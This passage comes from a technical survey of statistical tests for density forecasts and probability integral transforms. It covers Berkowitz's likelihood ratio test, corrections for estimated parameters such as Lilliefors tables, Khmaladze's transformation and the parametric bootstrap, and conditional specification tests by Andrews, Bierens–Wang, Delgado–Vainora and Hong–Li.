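Plots do not give a supervisor a uniform rule for different banks. Berkowitz wanted a formal test that would work with about 100 observations, since banks rarely had long records for their models, especially credit risk models, which often forecast a year ahead. An earlier PIT test by Crnkovic and Drachman, based on a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, needed about 1,000. The test in Berkowitz's working paper, which he published in final form in 2001, gains power by testing for only a few specific departures from correct specification.

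It starts from the normal scores z_t, which are independent standard normal variables under a correct model. Berkowitz fits a first-order autoregression to them,

z_t − μ = ρ(z_(t-1) − μ) + ε_t,

where ε_t is normal with variance σ². A correct model implies μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. The statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the best-fitting values and at these three,

LR = 2[log L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − log L(0, 1, 0)].

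Since the hypothesis fixes three parameters, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom when the model is right, and the 5% critical value is 7.81. To test independence alone, the analyst sets only ρ to zero, re-estimates the other two parameters, and uses 1 degree of freedom.

Ignoring the special treatment of the first observation, a short calculation shows what the statistic measures. At (0, 1, 0) the log-likelihood is −(n/2) log 2π − ½ Σ z_t². At the best fit it is −(n/2) log(2πσ̂²) − n/2. Let m be the average of the scores, s² their variance and r their lag-one autocorrelation. Then Σ z_t² = n(m² + s²), and the residual variance σ̂² is approximately s²(1 − r²). Substituting,

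LR ≈ n m² + n(s² − 1 − log s²) − n log(1 − r²).

The three terms measure the errors in the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation. Each is zero when its quantity matches the hypothesis and positive otherwise. Under a correct model, √n m, √(n/2)(s² − 1) and √n r are approximately independent standard normal variables. The three terms are approximately their squares, so the sum of the terms approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

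In the running example, the scores have mean 0, variance 1 and lag-one autocorrelation 0.5. The mean and variance terms contribute only sampling noise. With 100 observations, the autocorrelation term is −100 log(0.75), so the expected statistic is about 29 before estimation effects, compared with a critical value of 7.81. The model would pass only if the sample autocorrelation were below about 0.27, more than two and a half standard errors under its true value, and even then only if the sample mean and variance were almost exactly 0 and 1.

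Christoffersen's test does much worse on the same data because it uses only whether each observation falls below the forecast's 5% quantile, which discards most of the evidence. An observation falls below that quantile with probability 24% if the previous one did and 4% otherwise. The difference is large, but observations below the quantile are rare, and the same calculation for the Markov chain gives an expected statistic of only about 2.4, compared with a critical value of 5.99.

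Berkowitz found a similar contrast in simulations of a portfolio of three call options, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When the forecasts used a linear approximation instead of the exact option formula, his test rejected them in 88% of runs with 100 observations, while Christoffersen's test of the 95% VaR rejected them in under 1%. The advantage was smaller when the forecasts assumed constant volatility but the true volatility varied. Berkowitz's test then rejected in 28% of runs with 100 observations and 46% with 250, compared with 20% and 30% for Christoffersen's. Part of this smaller advantage is not real, because Berkowitz's test also rejected correct models in 7% to 11% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

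### Errors that the likelihood ratio test misses

LR depends only on the mean, the variance and one autocorrelation, so it cannot detect an error that leaves all three unchanged, even in a long sample. De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, gave examples that matter for banks. They simulated returns from a GARCH model whose noise has a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, then forecast them with three wrong models: a GARCH model with normal noise, a normal distribution with constant variance, and the long-run distribution of the returns. A bank makes the last error when it uses historical simulation, which gives equal weight to each of several hundred past days.

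They ran 10,000 simulations at each sample size from 500 to 4,000 and tested at the 5% level. The Jarque–Bera test checks whether skewness and kurtosis match those of a normal distribution. The ARCH test checks whether the squares of the last five scores help predict the next square.

| Forecast | Berkowitz's test | Jarque–Bera | ARCH test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with normal noise | 2–3% | 99–100% | 4–5% |
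| Normal, constant variance | 3–4% | 99–100% | 26–93% |
| Long-run distribution | 2–3% | 0% | 32–99% |

Berkowitz's test rejected these wrong models less often than it should reject a correct one. An extended version, which adds further lags and the squares of past scores as predictors, did little better, rejecting them 3% to 16% of the time. The squared terms predict the level of the next score, but volatility clustering affects only the score's magnitude. The additional tests detect and identify the errors, since the Jarque–Bera test responds to the distribution's shape and the ARCH test to the missed volatility clustering. They need to be used together because the long-run distribution, used as a forecast, passes every test of shape.

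The same happened with real data. On 1,000 daily forecasts for the S&P 500 from 1998 to 2002, de Raaij and Raunig obtained a p-value of 0.75 from Berkowitz's test for a model that assumed normal returns and estimated their variance from the last 250 days. Both other tests strongly rejected that model. Only a GARCH model with t noise passed all three. Software now often combines the checks. Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest*, for example, returns the Jarque–Bera statistic alongside the likelihood ratio because the likelihood ratio test assumes normality. Berkowitz also proposed a version of his test that uses only the tail of the distribution, for users who care mainly about large losses.

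Other authors have relaxed the test's assumptions. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, keep the autoregression but let its noise have a flexible density, the normal density multiplied by a squared polynomial and rescaled. This lets the test detect a wrong shape. With L lags and K polynomial terms, the statistic has L + K + 2 degrees of freedom. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) uses no parametric model of the dynamics and reports very high power against both dependence and wrong distributions.

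### Likelihood ratios, divergence and the log score

The likelihood ratio can also be read as a measure of how far the forecasts are from the truth. As the previous section showed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a forecast from the true distribution equals the divergence of its PIT distribution from uniformity. The equality comes from averaging, over outcomes drawn from the truth, both sides of

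log g_t(y_t) − log f_t(y_t) = log q_t(u_t).

Here q_t is the density of u_t. The identity still holds for the normal scores z_t, because z_t has density q_t(Φ(z)) times the standard normal density, which cancels when we compare z_t with a standard normal variable. Bao and colleagues credit this form of the identity to Berkowitz's 2001 article.

The true densities on the left are unknown, but an analyst can estimate the density of the scores on the right, as Berkowitz's test does with a normal autoregression. LR divided by 2n therefore estimates the part of the average divergence that such an autoregression can describe. In the running example, the divergence is −½ log(0.75), or 0.144 per observation, and the autoregression describes all of it, which is why the expected statistic is 2 × 100 × 0.144. If a GARCH model has the right variance but assumes normal noise when the true noise has a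 t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the divergence is about 0.047 per observation, and the autoregression describes none of it. A test that allowed for the t shape would have an expected statistic of about 47 with 500 observations.

The same identity links the test to the log score, log f_t(y_t), which is higher when the forecast gives higher density to the outcome that occurred. A forecast's expected log score is lower than the true distribution's by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. When two models forecast the same series, the true distribution's unknown score cancels, and the model with the higher average log score is closer to the true distribution by this measure. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend log scores for choosing between models that may all be wrong, and the PIT for judging whether a single model is adequate.

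The result that no ranking suits every user also applies to ranking by log score. When the truth is N(0, 1), the divergence is 0.32 for the forecast N(0, 4) and 0.5 for N(1, 1), so the log score favours N(0, 4). That forecast is better for Anna, who needs the mean, but much worse for Ben, who needs the mean square.

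## Correcting the tests for estimated parameters

The 5% critical values in the previous section assume that the forecast distributions contain no estimated parameters. A fitted model instead gives û_t = F_t(y_t; θ̂), where θ̂ estimates the correct parameter value θ_0. A longer sample does not solve this problem, because the estimation error and the smallest gap that a test on n observations can detect both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

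### Lilliefors's table for the normal distribution

Lilliefors (1967) studied the simplest case, independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables are valid only for a completely specified distribution, so he made a new table by simulation. For each sample size he drew 1,000 normal samples, standardized each by its own mean and standard deviation, and recorded the largest gap between the resulting empirical distribution function and the standard normal distribution function. The same table works for every normal distribution because standardizing removes the effect of the true mean and variance. Van Soest independently published the same method that year.

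Lilliefors's table was simulated with a thousand samples per size, which left visible random errors. *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality* (Dallal and Wilkinson, 1986) corrected the table, and *New Table and Numerical Approximations for Kolmogorov-Smirnov/Lilliefors/Van Soest Normality Test* (Molin and Abdi, 1998) recomputed it with 100,000 samples per size. With 50 observations, Molin and Abdi's 5% critical value is 0.125, whereas the textbook formula, 1.36/√n, gives 0.192. They also quote an approximation, 0.886/√(n + 1.5), that works for all but the smallest samples. Estimating the mean and variance therefore lowers the large-sample critical value from about 1.36/√n to about 0.89/√n.

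An analyst who uses the textbook value almost never rejects a correct normal model. In large samples the rejection rate is about 0.01% to 0.02%, instead of 5%. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) illustrates this with 10,000 samples, each of 2,500 standard normal values. When the test uses each sample's own mean and variance, the p-values are concentrated towards 1, whereas those of a valid test would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality* warns climate researchers, who often use the test this way, that the resulting errors are drastic and occur in large samples too.

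The textbook critical value makes the test reject correct models less often, but it also reduces the test's power to detect wrong ones. To reject a given wrong distribution, the analyst needs about (1.36/0.89)² = 2.3 times as many observations as with Lilliefors's value. Suppose the noise in a return series has a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, and the model assumes normal noise. The two distribution functions differ by at most 0.03. That difference exceeds Lilliefors's critical value once there are about 900 observations, but it exceeds the textbook value only after about 2,100, which is more than eight years of daily returns.

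### Why fitted PIT values look too uniform

For each r between 0 and 1, the scaled gap between the observed and the expected share of PIT values up to r is

V_n(r) = (1/√n) Σ [1{u_t ≤ r} − r],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, multiplied by √n, is the largest value of |V_n(r)|. If the u_t are independent and uniform, V_n(r) has variance r(1 − r), and in large samples V_n behaves like a Brownian bridge, a continuous random curve fixed at zero at both ends.

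Let V̂_n be the same curve computed from the fitted values û_t. A fitted value is at most r exactly when y_t is at most F_t⁻¹(r; θ̂), the estimated r-quantile. The true probability of this event is not r but F_t(F_t⁻¹(r; θ̂); θ_0), which differs from r by approximately −(∂F_t/∂θ)′(θ̂ − θ_0). Adding up these differences over the sample gives

V̂_n(r) = V_n(r) + g(r)′ √n(θ̂ − θ_0) + a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

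The vector g(r) is the large-sample average of −∂F_t/∂θ at the forecast's r-quantile. The calculation requires the minus sign, which Corradi and Swanson (2005) omit from the expansion in *Predictive Density Evaluation*, a survey of these tests. Neither g(r) nor the scaled estimation error √n(θ̂ − θ_0) shrinks as the sample grows, so the second term does not disappear.

In the normal case the two terms partly cancel. Take a variance of 1 and estimate only the mean, and write d(z) for the standard normal density at z = Φ⁻¹(r). Then g(r) = d(z). If the sample happens to contain too many high values, too few of the ideal PIT values lie below r and V_n(r) is negative. But the sample mean is then too high as well, which moves the forecasts up and makes the second term positive. The covariance between V_n(r) and the scaled error of the mean is −d(z), so V̂_n(r) has variance

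r(1 − r) − 2d(z)² + d(z)² = r(1 − r) − d(z)².

Also estimating the model's variance subtracts another ½z²d(z)² from the variance of the curve. At the median, the curve's variance falls from 0.25 to 0.25 − 1/(2π) = 0.091, and its standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.30. Maximum likelihood estimation has this effect in any smooth, correctly specified model, because it picks the parameters that best fit the sample, including its random variation. Some Bayesian checks have a similar problem, because they also use the same data to fit the model and to test it.

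Estimating the parameters distorts Berkowitz's likelihood ratio test in the same way. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to independent data and applies the test to the same data, the terms for the mean and the variance are zero in every sample. The remaining term has 1 degree of freedom and exceeds the usual 5% critical value of 7.81 in only about 0.5% of samples.

Out-of-sample PIT values have the opposite problem. If the mean comes from R earlier observations, its error is independent of the n observations under test, so the terms no longer offset each other. At the median the variance becomes 0.25 + 0.159 n/R. With equal numbers of observations for fitting and testing, it is 0.41, and a nominal 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a correct model about 11% of the time. Diebold and colleagues considered estimation error negligible with thousands of observations, but for a formal test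 what matters is whether the fitting sample is much longer than the test sample. (Under Dawid's prequential principle there would be no correction.)

### No single table for all models

Lilliefors's table covers one family of distributions. In 1973 James Durbin explained that once parameters are estimated, the limiting distribution of the test statistic can depend on the model and on the true parameter values, because g(r) does. The variance of V̂_n at the median is 0.130 for an exponential distribution with estimated mean, compared with 0.091 for the normal. Parameters that only shift or stretch a distribution, such as the mean and variance of a normal, drop out when the data are standardized, but parameters that change its shape do not. A t distribution with estimated degrees of freedom would therefore need a separate table for each value of that parameter. In a dynamic model, g(r) also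 averages over the histories that the process generates.

There are two common solutions, according to Kheifets (2018), in *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform*. One changes the statistic so that its limit is the same for every model. The other leaves the statistic alone and simulates its critical value for the model at hand. (Hong and Li's test takes another route, a slower-converging statistic in which estimation error becomes negligible.)

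### Khmaladze's martingale transformation

Estimating the parameters adds to V_n a combination of curves, the components of g(r). The model determines their shapes, but their coefficients, √n(θ̂ − θ_0), are unknown. In 1981, Estate Khmaladze proposed changing the statistic with a transformation that removes any combination of these curves.

It also removes a straight line. A Brownian bridge is a Brownian motion W(r), a random path with independent increments, minus the line r·W(1), which brings the path back to zero at r = 1. So put r and the components of g(r) together in one vector, h(r) = (r, g(r)′)′, and let ḣ be its derivative. The transformed curve is

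Ŵ_n(r) = V̂_n(r) − ∫₀^r ḣ(s)′ C(s)⁻¹ [∫_s^1 ḣ(τ) dV̂_n(τ)] ds, where C(s) = ∫_s^1 ḣ(τ)ḣ(τ)′ dτ.

The formula is a series of regressions from left to right. At each point s, it regresses the increments of V̂_n beyond s on ḣ, with fitted coefficient C(s)⁻¹[…], then uses this coefficient to predict the next increment and subtracts the prediction. This removes the effect of estimation. If V̂_n includes a term h(r)′c, with c unknown, that term adds C(s)c to the inner integral and therefore exactly c to the coefficient. The formula then subtracts ∫₀^r ḣ(s)′c ds, which equals h(r)′c because h(0) = 0. The remaining prediction errors add up to a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero. In large samples, this process behaves like a standard Brownian motion.

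Without estimated parameters, h(r) is r and the formula reduces to V_n(r) + ∫₀^r V_n(s)/(1 − s) ds. If 30 of 100 PIT values lie below s, the other 70 are predicted to be spread evenly between s and 1, and the transformed curve accumulates the departures from such predictions. For a normal distribution with estimated mean and variance, the regressions use 1, z and z², where z is again Φ⁻¹ of the position. *Testing Multivariate Distributions* (Bai and Chen, 2006) shows that the transformation is also simple for t distributions. In other models g can be laborious to derive. The calculation is least stable when s is close to 1, because few PIT values remain for the regression and C(s) is nearly singular.

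### Bai's test for dynamic models

In 2003 Jushan Bai used the transformation to test dynamic models. The hypothesis is that, for some parameter value θ_0,

P(y_t ≤ y | all relevant history) = F_t(y; θ_0) for every y and every t.

The analyst estimates θ, computes the û_t, forms V̂_n and transforms it into Ŵ_n. The test statistic is the largest value of |Ŵ_n(r)|. Under the hypothesis, its limit is the largest value of |W(r)| for a standard Brownian motion W on the interval from 0 to 1. This limit has no unknown quantities, so the same 5% critical value, about 2.24, applies to autoregressions, GARCH models and nonlinear models.

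The result requires that the estimator converge at the usual 1/√n rate and that F_t change smoothly with the parameters. The forecast densities and the derivatives of F_t must be bounded, and the averages that define g(r) must converge as the sample grows. The series need not be stationary, so its distribution may change over time. The information the model uses must be practically equivalent to all the relevant history. A GARCH model meets this condition even though its variance depends on returns from before the sample began, because their influence dies out. A model that omits a relevant lag violates it. Corradi and Swanson point out that one cannot in general check from the data whether the condition holds.

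Bai applied the test to returns on an equal-weighted index of New York Stock Exchange shares, testing both normal and t noise in a GARCH model. Bai and Chen note that assuming normal noise is likely to understate value at risk if the actual noise has heavy tails.

Bai's test is sure to detect non-uniform PIT values in a long enough sample, but it may not detect dependence. The statistic ignores the order of the û_t, so it can miss a model whose errors average out over time, like the N(0, 4/3) forecast in the running example. *Specification Tests for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (Kheifets, 2014) shows that the test can also miss the error in fitting a first-order autoregression to a series that depends on its last two values. If the noise is normal, the PIT values are uniform but dependent, and the expected value of V_n(r) is zero for every r.

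Kheifets also simulated data from a GARCH model with an additional autoregressive term in the mean, then tested a GARCH model without that term. With 100 observations, a Cramér–von Mises test of uniformity had no power for autoregressive coefficients between −0.6 and 0.4, and very little outside that range. With 300 observations, a test on pairs of successive PIT values, which also responds to dependence, had power close to 100% when the coefficient was at least 0.4 in absolute value. Both tests used simulated critical values, so the difference in power comes from what the statistics measure, not from how they handle estimation error.

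### The parametric bootstrap

The parametric bootstrap does for any model what Lilliefors did for the normal distribution. Both of Kheifets's papers use the same procedure:

1. Fit the model to the data, compute the PIT values at θ̂, and calculate the test statistic.
2. Simulate a new series of the same length from the fitted model, drawing each observation from the forecast distribution given the simulated past.
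3. Fit the model again to the simulated series, compute new PIT values at the new estimate, and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Kheifets recommends at least 1,000.
5. Reject the model at the 5% level if the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

The simulated series are generated from the model with parameters θ̂, so the simulated statistics show how the test behaves when the model is correct, including the effect of estimation. The true θ_0 differs slightly from θ̂, but this does not matter in large samples as long as the statistic's distribution changes smoothly with the parameters. If the model is wrong, the simulated series still follow it, so the critical value stays bounded while the statistic from the observed data grows with the sample size, provided that the statistic is sensitive to the misspecification.

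The second fit, in step 3, is essential because θ̂ holds the true parameters of each simulated series. Computing the simulated PIT values at θ̂ would therefore just reproduce the textbook critical value. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, warn that skipping the second fit makes tests overly conservative. In their example, the effect is large and does not vanish as the sample grows.

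Kheifets (2018) checked the procedure on a nonlinear model of British output growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. He simulated data from the model and from versions with heavier-tailed noise or an extra lag, then tested the original model on each. The first two tests in the table check whether the PIT values are uniform. The Jarque–Bera test again checks the distribution's shape, and the Ljung–Box test checks for autocorrelation at the first lag. Each cell gives the rejection rates at the 5% level with 100 and with 300 periods.

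| What the model gets wrong | Cramér–von Mises | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Jarque–Bera | Ljung–Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5%, 5% | 6%, 5% | 6%, 4% | 4%, 7% |
| t noise, 7 degrees of freedom | 28%, 77% | 20%, 62% | 57%, 95% | 5%, 6% |
| t noise, 5 degrees of freedom | 49%, 96% | 38%, 87% | 80%, 99% | 11%, 16% |
| Missing lag, coefficient 0.5 | 4%, 6% | 5%, 6% | 5%, 4% | 71%, 99% |
| Missing lag, coefficient 0.9 | 6%, 5% | 5%, 5% | 5%, 4% | 99%, 100% |

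The first row shows that the bootstrap keeps the size close to 5% even with 100 periods. It was less accurate in a simpler experiment with a normal distribution and no dynamics, where the uniformity tests rejected correct models only 1% to 3% of the time with 100 periods and 3% to 6% with 300. The last two rows show again that correcting for estimation does not help a test of uniformity detect missing dynamics. Kheifets advises analysts to start with the standard tests of moments and correlation, which are more powerful against the errors they target, and to add tests based on the whole distribution if the model passes.

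The main drawback is computing time, which was about 15 minutes for this model's 1,000 refits. Nonlinear models also sometimes fail to converge on a simulated series, and dropping many such series can bias the critical value. *Goodness-of-fit testing based on a weighted bootstrap* (2012) describes a faster method for independent observations. Instead of refitting the model, it randomly weights each observation's contribution to the expansion of V̂_n. In large samples, this gives the same critical values as refitting when the model is correct, and for some models with many parameters it cut computing time from about a day to minutes.

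### Choosing between the two

The transformation needs no simulation, but it requires mathematical work for each new model, almost all of which the bootstrap replaces with computing time. Kheifets prefers the bootstrap because it requires only the ability to estimate and simulate the model, but he considers the transformation useful for models that take very long to estimate. Bai and Chen emphasize the convenience of fixed critical values and report good size and power in their simulations.

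Direct comparisons of power are scarcer. Ghoudi, Laïb and Chaouch (2021), in *Joint parametric specification checking of conditional mean and volatility*, compared the martingale transformation with two ways of approximating the original statistic's distribution, resampling and direct numerical calculation. Both alternatives were generally slightly more powerful than the transformation. The tests concerned the conditional mean and variance rather than PIT values, and the resampling method used random weights instead of refitting, so this is only indirect evidence about Bai's test. The difference was also small enough that one could reasonably choose the most convenient method.

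The parametric bootstrap needs a complete model, including the dependence between observations, so it suits an analyst who wants to test the complete model. Another analyst may want to test only whether a series has, say, a normal long-run distribution, without modelling its dynamics. The critical value then depends on both the unknown parameters and the unknown dependence. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) addresses this by resampling blocks of consecutive observations, which preserve most of the dependence without modelling it. Corradi and Swanson had earlier used blocks to test PIT values when the model may omit relevant lags.

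*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (Can, Khmaladze and Laeven, 2026) introduces a transformation for testing models of the timing of events, such as deaths or software failures. When the parameters are known, a change of time scale turns a correct model's events into a standard Poisson process, much as the PIT turns observations into uniform values. As with the PIT, this result no longer holds when the parameters are estimated. The new transformation converts the limiting process into that of a chosen reference model with the same number of parameters, rather than removing the effect of estimation. The conversion is reversible, so no information is lost. One set of critical values then serves every model with that number of parameters. On death records for men in Luxembourg, the test rejected a Weibull model of mortality but not a Gompertz model, in which the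 risk of death rises exponentially with age.

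## Testing the whole conditional distribution

Even with correct critical values, most of the tests in the previous section can fail to detect a misspecified model whose errors cancel on average, because they pool the PIT values from all periods. Since 1997, econometricians have developed tests that also use the conditioning variables X_t, the quantities on which each forecast depends. In a time-series model, X_t usually contains past observations, such as y_(t-1).

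### Uniform given every value of the conditioning variables

Let F(y | x) be the model's distribution function for y_t when X_t = x, and G(y | x) the true one. For a fixed x, the density argument from the first section starts from

P(u_t ≤ r | X_t = x) = G(F⁻¹(r | x) | x).

The right-hand side equals r for every r only if G(y | x) = F(y | x) for every y. The conditional model is therefore correct if and only if u_t is uniform given every value of X_t, except possibly for a set of values with probability zero. *Conditional Distribution Specification Testing Based on Data-Dependent Partitions* (Delgado and Vainora, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, that u_t is uniform and independent of X_t. Testing a conditional model thus becomes a goodness-of-fit problem in which one known distribution, the uniform, must fit u_t at every x.

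Pooling the PIT values checks only the average over x. In the running example, the forecast is always N(0, 4/3). The share of PIT values below 0.5 is 31% when y_(t-1) = 1 and 69% when y_(t-1) = −1, and these errors cancel when the values are pooled.

Corradi and Swanson (2001), in *Bootstrap Conditional Distribution Tests In the Presence of Dynamic Misspecification*, warn that PIT values computed from regression residuals can be uniform even when the conditional model is false. An analyst can get the conditional mean or variance wrong and still find the right distribution for the resulting residuals.

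A test is consistent if its power against any fixed wrong model approaches 100% as the sample grows. No test of pooled PIT values is a consistent test of the conditional distribution.

### Andrews's conditional Kolmogorov test

Andrews (1997), in *A Conditional Kolmogorov Test*, extended the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to models with covariates. The statistic is the largest absolute value, over all u and v, of

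(1/√n) Σ [1{y_t ≤ u} − F(u | X_t; θ̂)] 1{X_t ≤ v}.

For each pair (u, v), the sum compares the number of cases with y_t ≤ u, among those with X_t ≤ v, to the number the model predicts. When X_t has several components, X_t ≤ v means every component is at most the corresponding component of v. Searching over all u and v is slow in that case, but Andrews showed that trying only the observed values is enough in large samples.

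Suppose an analyst has 300 independent pairs (X, y), each with the joint distribution of (y_(t-1), y_t) in the running example, and the model is N(0, 4/3) whatever X is. Half of the pairs have X ≤ 0, and the model gives y ≤ 0 a probability of 1/2, so at u = v = 0 it predicts 75 pairs with both values at most 0. The true probability is 1/3, so the data contain about 100 such pairs. If the model were right, the difference between the count and the prediction would have a standard deviation of about 6, so a difference of 25 is strong evidence against it.

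The test is consistent because a wrong model must leave such a gap somewhere. If F differs from G at some u, for a set of x values with positive probability, then the average of G(u | X) − F(u | X) over the cases with X ≤ v must be nonzero for some v. At that v, the gap scaled by √n grows without limit as n increases. Andrews also proved that the test has power against errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

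The critical value depends on the model, the parameters and the distribution of X, so Andrews used a parametric bootstrap. Each simulation keeps the observed X_t and draws new y_t from F(· | X_t; θ̂). The proofs assume independent observations. *Misspecification Testing in a Class of Conditional Distributional Models* (2012) takes the same approach for a wide range of models with covariates.

Delgado and Stute (2008), in *Distribution-free specification tests of conditional models*, wanted critical values that do not depend on the model. They first transform the data, which with a single covariate leads to the curve

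(1/√n) Σ [1{u_t ≤ r} − r] 1{X_t ≤ v}.

This differs from Andrews's statistic only in its threshold for y_t, which is the forecast's r-quantile and varies with X_t, rather than a fixed value u. Setting v to infinity gives the pooled curve V_n(r) from the previous section. Delgado and Stute apply a multivariate version of Khmaladze's martingale transformation to remove the effect of estimation. They use the transformed curve to construct consistent tests, tests aimed at particular errors, and Neyman-type smooth tests as a compromise between the two. Delgado and Vainora consider such transformations difficult to implement, especially with several covariates. Kheifets adds that the method does not extend to time series, where the covariates are lagged values of the same variable.

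### Characteristic functions and contingency tables

The indicators 1{y_t ≤ u} and 1{X_t ≤ v} are not the only functions that can reveal a wrong conditional distribution. Bierens and Wang replaced them with complex exponentials in *Integrated conditional moment tests for parametric conditional distributions* (2012). Their test compares the empirical characteristic function, the average of exp(iτy_t + iξ′X_t), with the one that the model implies:

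W_n(τ, ξ) = (1/√n) Σ [exp(iτy_t) − E_F(exp(iτY) | X_t)] exp(iξ′X_t).

Here i is the square root of −1, and E_F is the expectation under the fitted model. The statistic integrates |W_n(τ, ξ)|² over a range of τ and ξ. The test is consistent because different joint distributions have different characteristic functions. In the running example, with τ = ξ = 1, the true joint characteristic function is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, and under the N(0, 4/3) model it is exp(−4/3) ≈ 0.26.

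For many models the expectation E_F has no simple formula, so the simulated version of the test draws one artificial outcome ỹ_t from the fitted model for each X_t and replaces the expectation with exp(iτỹ_t). This adds some noise, but it only requires being able to simulate from the model, and it also works for discrete outcomes. Bierens and Wang applied it to models of health-care counts. *Integrated Conditional Moment Test for Parametric Conditional Distributions*, Li Wang's thesis, shows that the test also has power against errors of order 1/√n.

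Bierens (2023) explains why no single table of critical values works for all models in this family of tests. Under a correct model, the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables whose weights differ from case to case. However, at least for regression models, no other test is uniformly more powerful.

Delgado and Vainora give up consistency in exchange for a chi-squared table. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into L parts and the range of X into J parts, and then count the observations in each of the LJ cells. Let p_lj be the share of observations in cell (l, j), v_l the length of the l-th part of the interval, and q_j the share of observations with X in the j-th part. Under a correct model, u and X are independent, so p_lj should be close to v_l q_j. With known parameters, the Pearson statistic is

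n Σ (p_lj − v_l q_j)² / (v_l q_j),

where the sum runs over all cells. For the pairs from the running example, split both u and X at their medians. The true cell probabilities are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the model implies 1/4 for each. The mismatch adds n/9 to the statistic, or about 11 with 100 pairs, compared with a 5% critical value of 5.99.

That critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution with J(L − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom. Each estimated parameter removes one, so a model with p parameters leaves J(L − 1) − p, and the partition has to be fine enough to keep this positive. The Pearson statistic does not have a chi-squared distribution when it is computed with the usual maximum likelihood estimates, because those estimates use more information than the cell counts contain. The test therefore adjusts a preliminary estimate with one further step based on the grouped data. An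 analyst who wants to keep the maximum likelihood estimates can use a different quadratic form in the same counts, which has J(L − 1) degrees of freedom.

The analyst may let the data determine the cells, for example by cutting X at sample quantiles, without changing the limiting distribution. Andrews (1988), in *Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models*, had already developed general chi-squared tests with covariates and data-dependent cells. The new test uses the PIT, which makes the degrees of freedom known in advance. It cannot detect an error that leaves every cell probability unchanged, however large the sample. It still did well in Delgado and Vainora's simulations against consistent tests with bootstrap critical values, particularly with many covariates. Their theory covers only independent observations.

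### Hong and Li's density test

In a time series, the relevant conditioning variables may include the whole past, which is too much to put into Andrews's statistic. Rosenblatt's theorem offers a shortcut. If a model is right given the whole past, each u_t is independent of the earlier PIT values, so a test can use those instead of X_t. Hong and Li look at two PIT values at a time, u_t and u_(t-j). Under a correct model their joint density equals 1 everywhere on the unit square. The test has four steps:

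1. Fit the model and compute the PIT values û_t.
2. Estimate the joint density of (û_t, û_(t-j)) with a kernel estimator, which replaces each observed point with a small smooth bump and averages the bumps. The bandwidth h sets their width.
3. Integrate the squared difference between the estimated density and 1 over the unit square. Call the result M(j).
4. Standardize it as Q(j) = h[(n − j)M(j) − A_h]/√V_0, and reject the model at the 5% level if Q(j) exceeds 1.645.

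An ordinary kernel estimator underestimates the density near the edges of the square, because part of each kernel there falls outside. At u = 0, half of the kernel is outside, and the estimate tends to half of the true density. Hong and Li correct this bias by dividing by the share of the kernel that remains inside.

The constants A_h and V_0 depend only on the kernel and the bandwidth. A_h is necessary because the estimated density is noisy, so M(j) is positive even for a correct model. With the kernel (15/16)(1 − x²)², 1,000 observations and h = 0.1, M(j) averages about 0.056 under a correct model, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The test then rejects when M(j) exceeds about 0.068. In the running example, the integral for the true density at lag one is 0.5²/(1 − 0.5²) = 1/3. Smoothing lowers the estimate somewhat, but it remains far above 0.068. (The survey by Corradi and Swanson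 omits the factor h from Q(j). Without it the variance would grow indefinitely as h shrinks.)

Standard normal critical values apply even though the model has estimated parameters. An estimation error of order 1/√n changes the density of the PIT values by a similar amount. Step 3 squares this change, so it adds only about 1/n to M(j). The standard deviation of M(j) is of order 1/(nh), which is larger by a factor of 1/h. As the sample grows and h shrinks, the effect of estimation becomes negligible relative to this standard deviation.

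A misspecification of order 1/√n disappears in the same way, so Hong and Li's test has no power against errors of this size, which Andrews's test can detect. To detect an error half as large, Andrews's test needs about four times as many observations, while Hong and Li's needs about 5.3 times as many if the bandwidth h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6). The analyst also has to choose h, and Delgado and Vainora note that the rate of false rejections in tests of this kind can be sensitive to that choice. But they add that smoothing may have an advantage against very localized errors, such as a narrow spike in the density, which barely affect a distribution function.

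Hong and Li designed the test for models of short-term interest rates. A common model is the diffusion, in which the rate moves continuously. A drift term sets its expected direction, and the size of the random shocks depends on the current rate. Diffusions are Markov processes, so given today's rate, earlier rates don't help predict tomorrow's. Earlier tests compared only the long-run distribution of the rate with the model's. Those tests cannot distinguish between two diffusions that have the same long-run distribution but different day-to-day forecasts.

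*Nonparametric specification testing for continuous-time models with application to spot interest rates* (Hong and Li, 2002) tested several popular diffusion models on daily Eurodollar rates and overwhelmingly rejected them. The nonlinear drifts that some economists had proposed to improve the fit made little difference. GARCH, regime-switching and jump models did much better but were still far from adequate. Hong and Li concluded that the main fault of the diffusions was probably the Markov assumption. The published version, *Nonparametric specification testing for continuous-time models with applications to term structure* (Hong and Li, 2005), also rejected affine models of US Treasury yields, in which yields are linear functions of a few underlying factors.

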